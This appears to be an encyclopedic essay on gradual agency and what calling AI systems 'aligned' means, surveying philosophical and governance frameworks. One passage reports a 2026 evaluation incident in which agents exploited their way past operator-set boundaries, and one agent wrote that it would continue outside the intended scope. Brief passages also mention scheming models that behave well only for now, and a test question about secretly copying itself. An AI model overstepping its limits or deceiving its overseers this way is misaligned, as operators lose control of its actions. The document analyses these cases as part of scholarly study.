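# Degrees of agency and whether AI systems can be aligned by degree

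## What an alignment verdict says, and six systems to test it on

AI alignment is the project of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in line with what people intend or value. People who work on it often call a system "aligned" or "misaligned". An alignment verdict is a judgement that a system is aligned or misaligned with the aims or values of some person or group.

Agency is the capacity to act on information about the world in pursuit of goals. Accounts differ on what more it requires, but many philosophers and AI researchers hold that it comes in degrees, with no sharp line between agents and everything else. This view, called gradualism, makes alignment verdicts puzzling. An employee who is misaligned with an employer's aims is, roughly, pursuing different ones. A thermostat is barely an agent, if it is one at all, and when it overheats a room we call it faulty without supposing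 that it is pursuing anything. Most AI systems seem to fall somewhere between the two. It is unclear whether calling one of them "misaligned" means what it means for the employee or just means "faulty".

### A relation between a system and a principal

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) that alignment is a binary relation, meaning that x is aligned with y when the two agree or fit together. A verdict on an AI system therefore has to specify both the thing that must fit, which is the bearer of the verdict, and what it must fit. Researchers disagree about both. Some take the bearer to be a system's measurable behaviour on a task, others the system together with the social setting of its use, and others the target towards which some future, very capable system would optimise.

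At the other end of the relation stands the principal, the person or group whose aims or values the system should serve. The term comes from economics, where a principal hands a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies it to AI and argues that a verdict has to specify for whom a system is aligned, to what degree and by what standard. The principal may be the user, the designer, the company that deploys the system or a person whom its decisions affect, and these people can want different things. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its designers wish while critics call it misaligned with truthfulness or social cohesion. (In economics "agent" means only the party that acts on the principal's behalf, so the label does not settle whether a piece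 of software is an agent in the philosophers' sense.)

The target of alignment also varies. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in distinguishing five things a system might have to match: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Choosing among them is a large subject, but no choice of principal or target settles the puzzle about agency, which is what sort of thing can be aligned.

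### What a system does and what it aims at

Definitions of alignment fall into two broad families. Behavioural definitions concern what a system does. Jha and colleagues give one called Task Reliability, under which an AI is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short, in at least one respect, of the most competent outputs possible. An image-captioning program that mistakes a husky for a wolf is to that extent misaligned, whatever the reason for the mistake. The definition extends easily beyond AI to the thermostat. A thermostat that heats a room to 25 degrees when the dial is set to 20 does not do what the householder wants.

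Some writers judge a system by its effects on society, which also requires no view about its aims. Großmann objects to inferring misalignment from harmful outcomes alone, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, it would have done well by the intentions and knowledge of the time. But if Transformers led to severe harm decades later, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a verdict based purely on consequences. The objection seems right for any verdict that people want to test in advance, though it does not count against behavioural definitions that set the target beforehand.

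Motivational definitions concern what a system aims at. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system intent aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. Anthropic similarly describes "agentic misalignment" as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions.

The two families can disagree in both directions. A travel assistant who sincerely tries to book the right train but misreads the date fails the behavioural test and passes the motivational one. The reverse case is more troubling for safety. A system with the wrong objectives may behave well because doing so serves those objectives for now. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats good behaviour as a weaker signal of alignment the more capable a system is,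 though it cautions that the evidence for deliberate scheming was still limited and often anecdotal.

Only the motivational family clearly involves agency, because only something with aims can try. Christiano's definition is hard to apply to simple systems. Under a literal reading of its second half, anything that is not trying to do what people want is misaligned, including a brick, which is not trying to do anything. Christiano's example, a system that wants paperclips where humanity wants to flourish, suggests a narrower meaning, in which a misaligned system is trying to do something else. The definition gives no guidance on partial agents, which fall between trying to do something else and trying to do nothing.

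Many working definitions fall between the two families. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, quote a common definition that covers a system's goals, values and behaviours together. They add that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, the leading systems have, so current research in practice deals only with behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. It uses "knowing" broadly, so that a system "knows" a reason for its output if that reason is present in the system or in its training process. If a system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mere mistake,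 whereas harm that stems from incorrect training data counts as misalignment. On this reading, a wrong label in a data set is enough for the system to count as knowing, whether or not it has anything we should call a belief.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define alignment as the extent of agreement between a system's goals and a set of human values or preferences. They say a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps to predict its behavioural tendencies. This is a motivational definition by its wording, but it may require very little agency. For example, attributing to a thermostat the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour rather well.

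Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, rejects such talk for language models altogether, arguing that they have no goals, intentions or values. On this account, misalignment can only be a mismatch between their outputs and what human readers expect, not a divergence between their goals and human values. Fenoglio regards attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat as a harmless shortcut, but thinks the fluency of language models leads people to take the same shortcut literally. LaCroix agrees that artificial agents have no inherent values, only the objective functions (mathematical statements of what to optimise) that people program into them. LaCroix still speaks of misaligned objectives, because nobody can specify such a function completely and correctly. Denying that AI systems have values of their own therefore leaves open how the word "misaligned" should be used.

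### Three conditions of agency

If some verdicts concern aims, it matters what it takes to have them. An intentional agent, according to the philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, is an entity that meets at least three conditions:

1. It has representational states, which encode its "beliefs" about how things are.
2. It has motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals" about how things should be.
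3. It has the capacity to act on its surroundings under the guidance of both kinds of state, pursuing its goals in whatever way its beliefs recommend.

In List's example, someone believes there is tea in the kitchen, desires tea, and goes to the kitchen to get some. The belief and the desire together explain why the person goes.

The three conditions do not require consciousness, language or moral reasoning, and List accepts that agents range from simple to complex. Animals, autonomous robots and organised collectives can all qualify. List decides particular cases with a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the "intentional stance", which involves treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires and seeing whether this explains and predicts its behaviour. The method works for people and complex animals, but physics is better at explaining and predicting what a volcano does.

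Whether a thermostat meets the conditions depends on how strictly they are read. Its sensor reading varies with the temperature, its setting determines the temperature it brings about, and its switch responds to the difference. A generous reader could count the sensor reading as a tiny belief and the setting as a tiny desire, though a strict reader would see only a sensor and a switch. List leans towards the strict reading for the simplest systems, suggesting that some AI systems with limited capacities might be better seen as advanced tools. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid choosing between the two readings. They credit a motion-sensitive light switch with the most basic dimension of agency, a disposition to respond to stimuli in fixed ways, but add that this does not amount to much agency.

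### Language models, scaffolds and the six systems

Two of the six systems need some explanation first. A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce new text. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is; the software around it picks a fragment, appends it and repeats the step. The user's input is called the prompt. A model is normally one component of a larger product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

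A scaffold is the software around a language model that lets it act over many steps. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe it, the scaffold collects information from the environment and converts it into a form the model can process, with dates and sources attached. It then scans the model's output for commands and executes them with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a store of notes that serves as memory. The results go back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. If the model outputs "delete the file", those words are only text until the scaffold executes them. Developers call the model and scaffold together an AI agent, a technical label that again leaves open how much agency the system has.

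Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use an invented case to show how much answering a questionnaire differs from acting as an agent. A language model answering a questionnaire might read in a few plain paragraphs that its developer will replace it tomorrow, and then be asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would have to find the relevant fact in a mass of material that included lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and it would be able to act on what it found. They doubt that answers to the questionnaire reveal much about how the agent would behave, though they concede that the question is still open. Their doubt is reason enough to treat the bare model and the agent as separate test cases.

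The six systems are these:

- A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off to keep it near a setting. Its principal is the person who sets the dial.
- A chess engine chooses moves in a game of chess, and one of them, AlphaZero, learned to play at championship level through games against itself. Its ability is very high and reaches no further than the board.
- A sheepdog gathers and drives a flock at a shepherd's command. Unlike the engine it also has hunger, fear and interests of its own, some of which have nothing to do with the shepherd.
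- A language model that only answers prompts returns text to a user and has neither tools nor a memory that outlasts the conversation. It affects the wider world only through people who read the text and act on it.
- A language model agent is a model of the same kind inside a scaffold with tools and memory, at work on a task such as repairing a large program. It can alter files and send messages before any person has read its output.
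- A company is an organised collective that makes and carries out decisions through its members. List and others regard some companies as group agents, with goals and beliefs distinct from those of the people in them.

For the fifth system, the choice of definition already has practical consequences. In July 2026, a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began when models under evaluation, pursuing a narrow benchmark objective, chained together exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond the boundary their operators had set. Großmann reports that the evaluation organisation METR called the episode a "misalignment incident". One agent had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue anyway, since the task was impossible otherwise and its peers were doing the same. Fenoglio describes the same episode as unsupervised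 execution. On this reading, the models optimised the goal they were given along a path that nobody had specified and adopted no goal of their own, and responsibility stays with the people who set the objective and the permissions.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. METR's verdict, as Großmann presents it, rests on a definition that counts unauthorised or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. Fenoglio could accept the verdict in that sense and would reject only the further claim that the system was an agent whose aims diverged from those of its operators. More detailed logs would not persuade Fenoglio of that claim, because Fenoglio holds that agency in the relevant sense depends on standing in a practice of mutual accountability, which no behavioural evidence can establish.

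There are four possible views of how a system's agency bears on alignment verdicts about it. The agency-neutral view is that these verdicts concern behaviour or effects and don't require agency. The threshold view is that they apply only to systems with enough agency, and apply fully to all of those. The partial-application view is that "aligned" and "misaligned" are only partly true of a partial agent. The proportional view is that a verdict can be fully true of a weak agent, but matters in proportion to the system's agency.

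## Agency as a matter of degree

The partial-application view and the proportional view make sense only if something can be an agent to a limited extent. The threshold view doesn't require this, but it would be easier to apply if a clear line separated agents from everything else. Many writers who deny that such a line exists begin with the example of a thermostat.

### Dennett's and McCarthy's thermostats

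Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. One objection is that this definition would include everything. Dennett's own example was a lectern, which we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett answered that the prediction is worthless, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, however, we often have no other practical way to predict what they will do.

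This answer seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and Martians with perfect physics might understand us the same way. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone looks for it. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

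Dennett thought it too generous to ascribe even half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler to a thermostat, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to a different sensor and switch, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat step by step. It gets an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that a device in Winnipeg in December is probably somewhere cold. Later it buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without a rebuild, and its internal states become more definitely about heat and about this particular room. Dennett found "no magic moment" in the series at which real representation begins. Thermostats and people differ in degree, but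 so greatly that understanding thermostats is little help in understanding people.

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, came to a similar position from computer science. McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but barely useful. McCarthy allowed the thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on.

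We should ascribe to a thing the fewest beliefs that account for what it does, so a stone, which does nothing, gets none. Complexity alone doesn't justify ascribing beliefs either. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to find beliefs to ascribe to it. McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, without asking whether a machine has a mind, because machines had few such qualities and different machines had different ones. McCarthy's own heating system shows that a machine can have some of these qualities and lack closely related ones. When the upstairs of the house overheated, a stuck valve had kept the downstairs controller from turning off the hot water, and neither thermostat had a false belief. In McCarthy's terms, the controller could try and fail, but it could not know that it had failed.

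For McCarthy, a thermostat fully has its few beliefs, and systems differ in how many beliefs and goals they have and how rich these are. This matters for judging whether a system is aligned, because a system could have very little agency and still plainly have a goal.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought there was a principled reason to treat animals and thermostats differently. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he points out that an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many kinds of sensory input, and that no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food identifies what they have in common. A single mechanism accounts for everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. Bennett's condition separates the two, but it also seems to come in degrees, since behaviour can be more or less varied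 and more or less fully explained by a single mechanism.

### The arguments from origins and from usefulness

Gradualists also argue from evolution, which made agents out of parts that were not agents. Chai and Railton describe a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. They see little reason to deny some claim to agency to the larva, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and turns itself on when dust builds up. The earliest agents needed only enough capacity to survive and reproduce where they were, and more capable ones evolved later. If each generation differed only slightly from its parents, it is hard to see how any individual could have been the first agent.

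A similar difficulty arises in human development. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, asks when an infant becomes an agent and raises the possibility that infants already are agents and develop more complex ways of controlling what they do.

The history of agency makes a sharp starting point unlikely, but it doesn't show that human agency is merely more of what the sponge larva has. Slow change can still produce something new. A frog, for example, is not just a more advanced tadpole, even though there is no exact moment when a tadpole becomes a frog.

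The argument from usefulness concerns which definition of agency helps people think clearly about the systems around them. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) object to "threshold conceptions", which set conditions that anything must meet to count as an agent at all. (This threshold is separate from any threshold for judging a system aligned.) If the condition is consciousness, or the capacity to form intentions, chatbots fail it and the inquiry tends to stop there, although chatbots already affect friendship, commerce and politics. One of their examples is CarynAI, a "virtual girlfriend" that an influencer had trained on recordings of herself. It cost a dollar a minute and had around 1,000 customers in May 2023. Symons and Abumusab expect most AI ethicists to ask about consent and privacy here and to neglect the effects on relationships and social norms, which depend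 partly on what kind of agent the chatbot is.

Symons and Abumusab use a minimal account of agency from Barandiaran and colleagues. On this account, an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is itself the source of changes in how it interacts with them, and makes those changes according to some norm. A gliding bird qualifies because it keeps correcting its flight path, but a cloud does not, because physical forces alone determine where it goes. Symons and Abumusab argue that a chatbot is a distinguishable party to a conversation and shapes its replies by built-in rules, so it has at least minimal agency in social settings, even if it has none elsewhere.

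They make the same case with a self-driving car. After a crash on autopilot, we have to separate the car's decisions from the driver's before we can fairly blame the driver or the developer. The car may also have a good deal of agency on a quiet highway and less in a busy city centre. Their example of anti-lock brakes is less persuasive. The brakes adjust faster than any driver could, but speed alone doesn't make something an agent, since a fuse also reacts faster than any electrician.

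A critic could accept nearly all of this but reserve the word "agent" for something stricter, and describe the chatbot and the car by their capacities instead. Usefulness is a good reason to record differences of degree, but a weaker reason to think they are all differences in agency. Symons and Abumusab take no position on whether moral agency requires a threshold.

### Three claims that come apart

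Discussions of gradualism often conflate three claims. The first is that agency has degrees, so that some agents are more fully agents than others. The second is that agency has no sharp lower limit. The third and strongest is that all agents differ only in degree, so that a person has much more agency than a thermostat but not a different kind.

Something can come in degrees and still have a sharp lower limit, as speed does, since a car is either moving or standing still. Things that differ in kind can also have a blurred boundary between them, as a tadpole and a frog do. Gradualism itself does not include the boldest claim.

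Dennett comes close to holding all three, but most recent gradualists don't go so far. Symons and Abumusab write of kinds of agency as well as degrees, and Chai and Railton suggest that certain combinations of capacities may form distinct types of agent. Human agency could therefore be special in kind even if gradualism is true and agency evolved slowly.

### Reasons, self-government and choice

The standard philosophical account of action comes from Donald Davidson. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) summarises it as the view that behaviour is an action only if the agent does it intentionally and for reasons, and only if the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. The account explains the distinction almost everyone draws between actions and mere movements. In Wong's examples, raising a hand to greet someone differs from having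 the hand rise because of a magnetic pulse to the brain, and a deliberate kick differs from a knee reflex. The movements may look the same, but only the greeting and the deliberate kick are done for reasons.

Wong adds that this contrast shows only whether a particular behaviour is an action, not whether the thing that produced it is an agent, which is a prior question. Philosophers rarely asked that question because they mostly discussed healthy adults, whose agency nobody doubts. Even a perfectly sharp line between a kick and a reflex in adults would not help us decide whether sponge larvae or software are agents.

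Davidson argued that without language animals have no thoughts, and so presumably no reasons either. The study notes *Donald Davidson* trace the idea to Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but cannot expect him to beat it tomorrow. Davidson's claim goes much further than the remark, which allows the dog at least one expectation. His argument depends on the phrase "concept of belief", and in *Davidson on Believers* Adina Roskies uses evidence from animal and child psychology to show that the argument fails on each of several readings of that phrase. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

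Christine Korsgaard, working in the Kantian tradition, gives a more generous account. Kohler (2021), in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, explains that for Korsgaard all agency, animal and human, answers to a standard of self-constitution, which means roughly that an agent makes and keeps itself a unified self by acting. Animals do this by following their instincts. People can also step back from an impulse, ask whether it is a good reason to act, and govern themselves by principles they choose. For Korsgaard, only this is agency in the full sense, but *Animal Selves and the Good* holds that having a unified self is a matter of degree among animals too.

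Another account distinguishes agents from other systems by where their behaviour originates. Van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, describes acting as engaging with one's surroundings in a way that originates with oneself and that outside factors explain only indirectly. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) use this idea to reply to Symons and Abumusab in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They argue that agents are systems that things can be "up to". In their view, it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, though not whether it sheds hair, and it is not up to a Mars rover whether or how it explores. What is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, the ways it can act, and what it has learned and done as an individual. Agents can also form new goals. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone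 may start trying to crack whatever else it finds.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that most philosophical definitions are too human-centred, but they maintain that being an agent is categorically different from having some agent-like qualities, mainly because the difference affects how we should treat a system. If language models were agents like us, we could trust them with responsibilities and let them work without supervision, whereas a merely agent-like system needs fail-safes. This seems to be a test of trustworthiness more than agency. A cat is an agent by their own account, but we still sensibly take precautions around it. Their conditions also look like matters of degree. Behaviour may reflect a system's individual history a little in one case and a great deal in another, and it is hard to see where the categorical line between them would fall.

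Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible, because a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does. Such commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and the ability to take its actions as its own. Keshet holds that language models have neither. A thermometer illustrates the lack of meaning. Its reading of 22 degrees is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but not made a mistake.

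Sampling picks each next fragment of text at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Keshet argues that this variation can look like choice but comes from chance rather than deliberation, and that producing something by chance does not make one its author. Keshet extends the argument to models that write out reasoning before they answer. Such a model may generate several explanations and return the most frequent one without endorsing it as its own conclusion.

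Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but the argument depends little on sampling. Developers can remove the randomness by having the software always take the likeliest fragment, and this leaves the question of agency unchanged. The argument depends mainly on the claim about meaning, and here Keshet and Dennett disagree about people as much as about machines. Dennett held that a person's belief and a thermostat's state are about a particular boiler for the same sort of reason, which is how each system connects to the world. If so, people have far richer connections than thermostats but no special inner meaning that machines lack. It is hard to think of an experiment on language models that would settle this.

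Keshet's conditions are for moral responsibility. Nobody holds a sheepdog morally responsible for scattering a flock, but it may still be an agent. A language model could likewise fail all of Keshet's conditions and still have a simpler kind of agency.

### The thermostat, the sheepdog and the language model

The two sides disagree least about the thermostat, since gradualists think it has barely any agency and their opponents think it has none. Dennett himself considered it about the most degenerate case that could hold anyone's attention.

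The sheepdog is a difficult case for the strictest accounts of agency. A shepherd who says that the dog thinks a ewe is behind the wall and wants to fetch her can predict what it will do next. Hardly anyone could predict that from the dog's physiology. On Davidson's view, the shepherd's description has to be a figure of speech, but Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil can take it literally. A dog that ignores a whistle to chase a hare is also a good example of something being up to an animal. But the dog cannot ask whether herding is worth doing, so it has agency in Korsgaard's broad sense and lacks self-government.

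A language model that only answers prompts is awkward for gradualists, because Dennett's own ideas support different conclusions about how much agency it has. If we treat the model as a well-informed speaker who wants to answer the question, we can predict a good deal of what it will write, which we could not do by inspecting its billions of parameters, so it does rather well by that test. But Dennett's thermostat came to have definite beliefs about heat by acquiring more links to the world, and this model only receives and produces text. It can describe Winnipeg in December but has no way of feeling the cold. It is far ahead of the sheepdog in some respects and far behind in others, so it has no obvious place on a single scale from thermostat to person. This is one reason some researchers describe agency along several dimensions.

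Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that current language models are not yet agents, because people prescribe what the models should learn and how. A model that only answers prompts is an especially clear case, since it keeps no memory after the conversation and so has hardly any individual history to act on. But they do not rule out software agents in principle. They discuss an experiment by Park and colleagues in which language models controlled characters in a simulated town, each with its own stored memories and plans, and they think one can argue that these characters are genuine agents within the simulation.

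### Levels of agency with degrees inside them

Some philosophers have proposed a compromise, in which agency has distinct levels and a system can be higher or lower within a level. Longin supports it because a diagnostic program and a humanoid robot have the same status under either of two existing accounts. No AI system is an agent on Davidson's account, while every AI system and even a biological cell is an agent on Longin's reading of the minimal account from Barandiaran and colleagues. Longin therefore puts minimal agency at the bottom of a scale and Davidson's intentional agency at the top, with other kinds between them. A candidate for the middle is the set of abilities that some psychologists use to explain how young children and apes keep track of others' beliefs without fully developed concepts. For example, a system at this level registers where an object is and keeps acting as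 if the object were there after someone has moved it.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency. A bacterium that moves towards nutrients and away from harm is a basic agent. Autonomous agents set their own goals, choose from a decent range of options and can revise the values they act on. In an example from Joseph Raz, a man trapped in a pit can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later, so he is hardly directing his own life. Moral agents can also be answerable to moral requirements. We don't blame a bear for stealing food from campers because it isn't answerable in this way. Autonomy also comes in degrees. A self-driving car has more of it than a remote-controlled one, and a mature human has far more than either.

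Under the compromise, gradualists are right that a thing can be an agent without reasons or reflection, and that agents at the same level can differ in degree. Their opponents are right that the higher levels bring in something new, since getting better at steering towards nutrients never amounts to questioning one's own values. Gradualists have to give up only the claim that all differences between agents are differences of degree, which many of them never made. Davidson's followers have to give up more, because they must accept that bacteria are agents. Korsgaard has to give up very little, because she already combines a special human form of agency with degrees of agency among animals.

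Researchers who agree on the levels of agency can still disagree about which systems reach them. Longin thinks that AI systems in general reach the lowest level, whereas Formosa and colleagues think that current ones do not, although bacteria do. The disagreement is about whose goals count. Longin says that every AI system trivially has a guiding norm because its developers programmed it to pursue some goal, but also describes the relevant norms as ones that the system generates itself, and a programmed goal doesn't obviously qualify. Formosa and colleagues deny AI systems agency because the systems pursue pre-programmed objectives. But a bacterium did not choose survival as its goal either. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil observe that every autonomous system starts with goals given by a designer, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, nature.

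The bacterium does at least sustain itself through its own activity, as Formosa and colleagues also emphasise. This distinguishes it from a language model, though the difference may have more to do with being alive than with being an agent.

Anyone who holds the threshold view of alignment verdicts would have to choose one of these levels as the threshold. If they chose basic agency, the prompt-answering model would qualify only if goals supplied by developers are enough. If they chose reflective self-government, the sheepdog would not qualify, and neither would any current AI system if Formosa and colleagues are right.

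## Agency profiles with several dimensions

A sheepdog and a language model that answers prompts are hard to place on one scale of agency. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung uses five scales instead. A system's agency profile is its level on each scale, and Dung pictures this profile as a point in a five-dimensional space.

### Dung's five dimensions

The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system has a minimal amount of it if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them. Dung follows Dennett in holding that a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps us predict, understand or control its behavior. This covers every living thing, down to bacteria that avoid noxious stimuli, and also a chess program that we understand better by supposing that it wants the opponent's queen. A pocket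 calculator doesn't qualify, because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. The high form is goal-directed control, in which a system represents how good various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and then picks the action with the highest expected value. A creature that acts from habit has learned only that an action tends to have good results in a certain situation. Dung thinks it is unclear how many animals are capable of more than habit.

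Autonomy is the ability to function without deliberate intervention from outside. Anything that can start behaving by itself is minimally autonomous, including all animals and some video-game characters but not a television. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what it started with, and it can develop goals that no designer gave it. Cats are highly autonomous because they gain new preferences over their lives.

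Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without anyone else's help. A system has no efficacy if it only presents information for a human to act on. It has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and corrects it, and high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring. Animals have high efficacy, and a video-game character has low efficacy because its world is virtual. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on the other four dimensions.

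Planning begins with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means the system has learned that an outcome can be worth reaching because it makes a better one possible later. A hard-wired sequence of steps doesn't count. Dung expects to find this sensitivity in all mammals and many other animals, such as scrub jays. Reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error with numerical rewards, have it too, because their training favours the largest total reward over time rather than the largest immediate one. Systems with more of this ability can make coherent plans over longer periods.

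Intentionality, the capacity to act for reasons, is the dimension closest to the views of Davidson and Korsgaard. Dung holds that a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or reject them. Beliefs here are states that carry information, combine flexibly with one another and with different desires, and change in the light of new evidence. Dung places reflection at the highest level, so a system with beliefs but no reflection would presumably rank lower. Humans have intentionality, and intelligent animals perhaps have some.

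None of the five dimensions requires consciousness, which Dung considers an advantage because consciousness is hard to study. Goal-directedness is a precondition for the rest. A robot that chose its movements at random might start on its own and knock things over, but Dung would not call it an agent to any degree.

### Profiles for governing AI systems

Dung's profiles are meant to cover animals as well as machines. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, had a more practical aim, which was to help developers and policymakers match oversight to particular AI systems. They use four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) with levels from 0 to 5. *Nature* published a version on 12 August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, and the abstract reprinted by The Living Library lists the same four. The 2025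 paper grades three of them like this:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates a single task | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks while the principal stands ready to take over | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
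| 3 | Does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Needs no oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit | Every human cognitive task |

The autonomy levels are adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact) with how consequential the environment is (simulated, reachable only through people, or physical). If we rank each from 1 to 3, the efficacy level is the sum of the two ranks minus one. For example, constrained impact in a simulation is level 1, and comprehensive impact on the physical world is level 5. A system that can only observe is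 level 0.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scheme to four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to tools; and a Waymo self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
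| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Two lists of dimensions can use the same terms and still score the same system differently. Dung gives ChatGPT no autonomy, because it acts only when prompted, and no efficacy, because it only produces text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 2 for each, because it works out its replies by itself and can influence what its readers think and do.

### Two lists about harm and control

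In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) wanted to anticipate harms and to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. They name four characteristics that tend to increase agency, especially in combination, but do not define agency itself. The four are underspecification (the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the document, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. They deliberately leave out autonomy because they think it mixes several things together. Many factory robots, for example, run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. Chan and colleagues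 describe such robots as autonomous but without agency.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) chose three dimensions of agency that a regulator might one day measure inside a language model. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, for instance by favouring one way of solving problems whatever the job requires. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking for clarification, and goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying to reach a goal when its first attempts fail. They propose training probes, which are simple statistical detectors, to read each dimension from the model's internal activity, and then shifting that activity with an "agency slider". They report no test results. They want a separate slider for each dimension because an agent may need more of one than another. In one of their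 examples, an agent that runs critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and little independence but high persistence, so that it is reliable and still easy to correct.

The four lists line up roughly as follows.

| | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chan and colleagues | Boddy and Joseph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Comparing animals and machines | Matching oversight to systems | Anticipating harms | Measuring and limiting agency |
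| Pursuit of goals | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness | Goal persistence |
| Acting without guidance | Autonomy | Autonomy | Underspecification | Independent operation |
| Direct effects on the world | Efficacy | Efficacy | Directness of impact | |
| Acting over long periods | Planning | Part of goal complexity | Long-term planning | Part of goal persistence |
| Found on one list only | Intentionality | Generality | | Preference rigidity |

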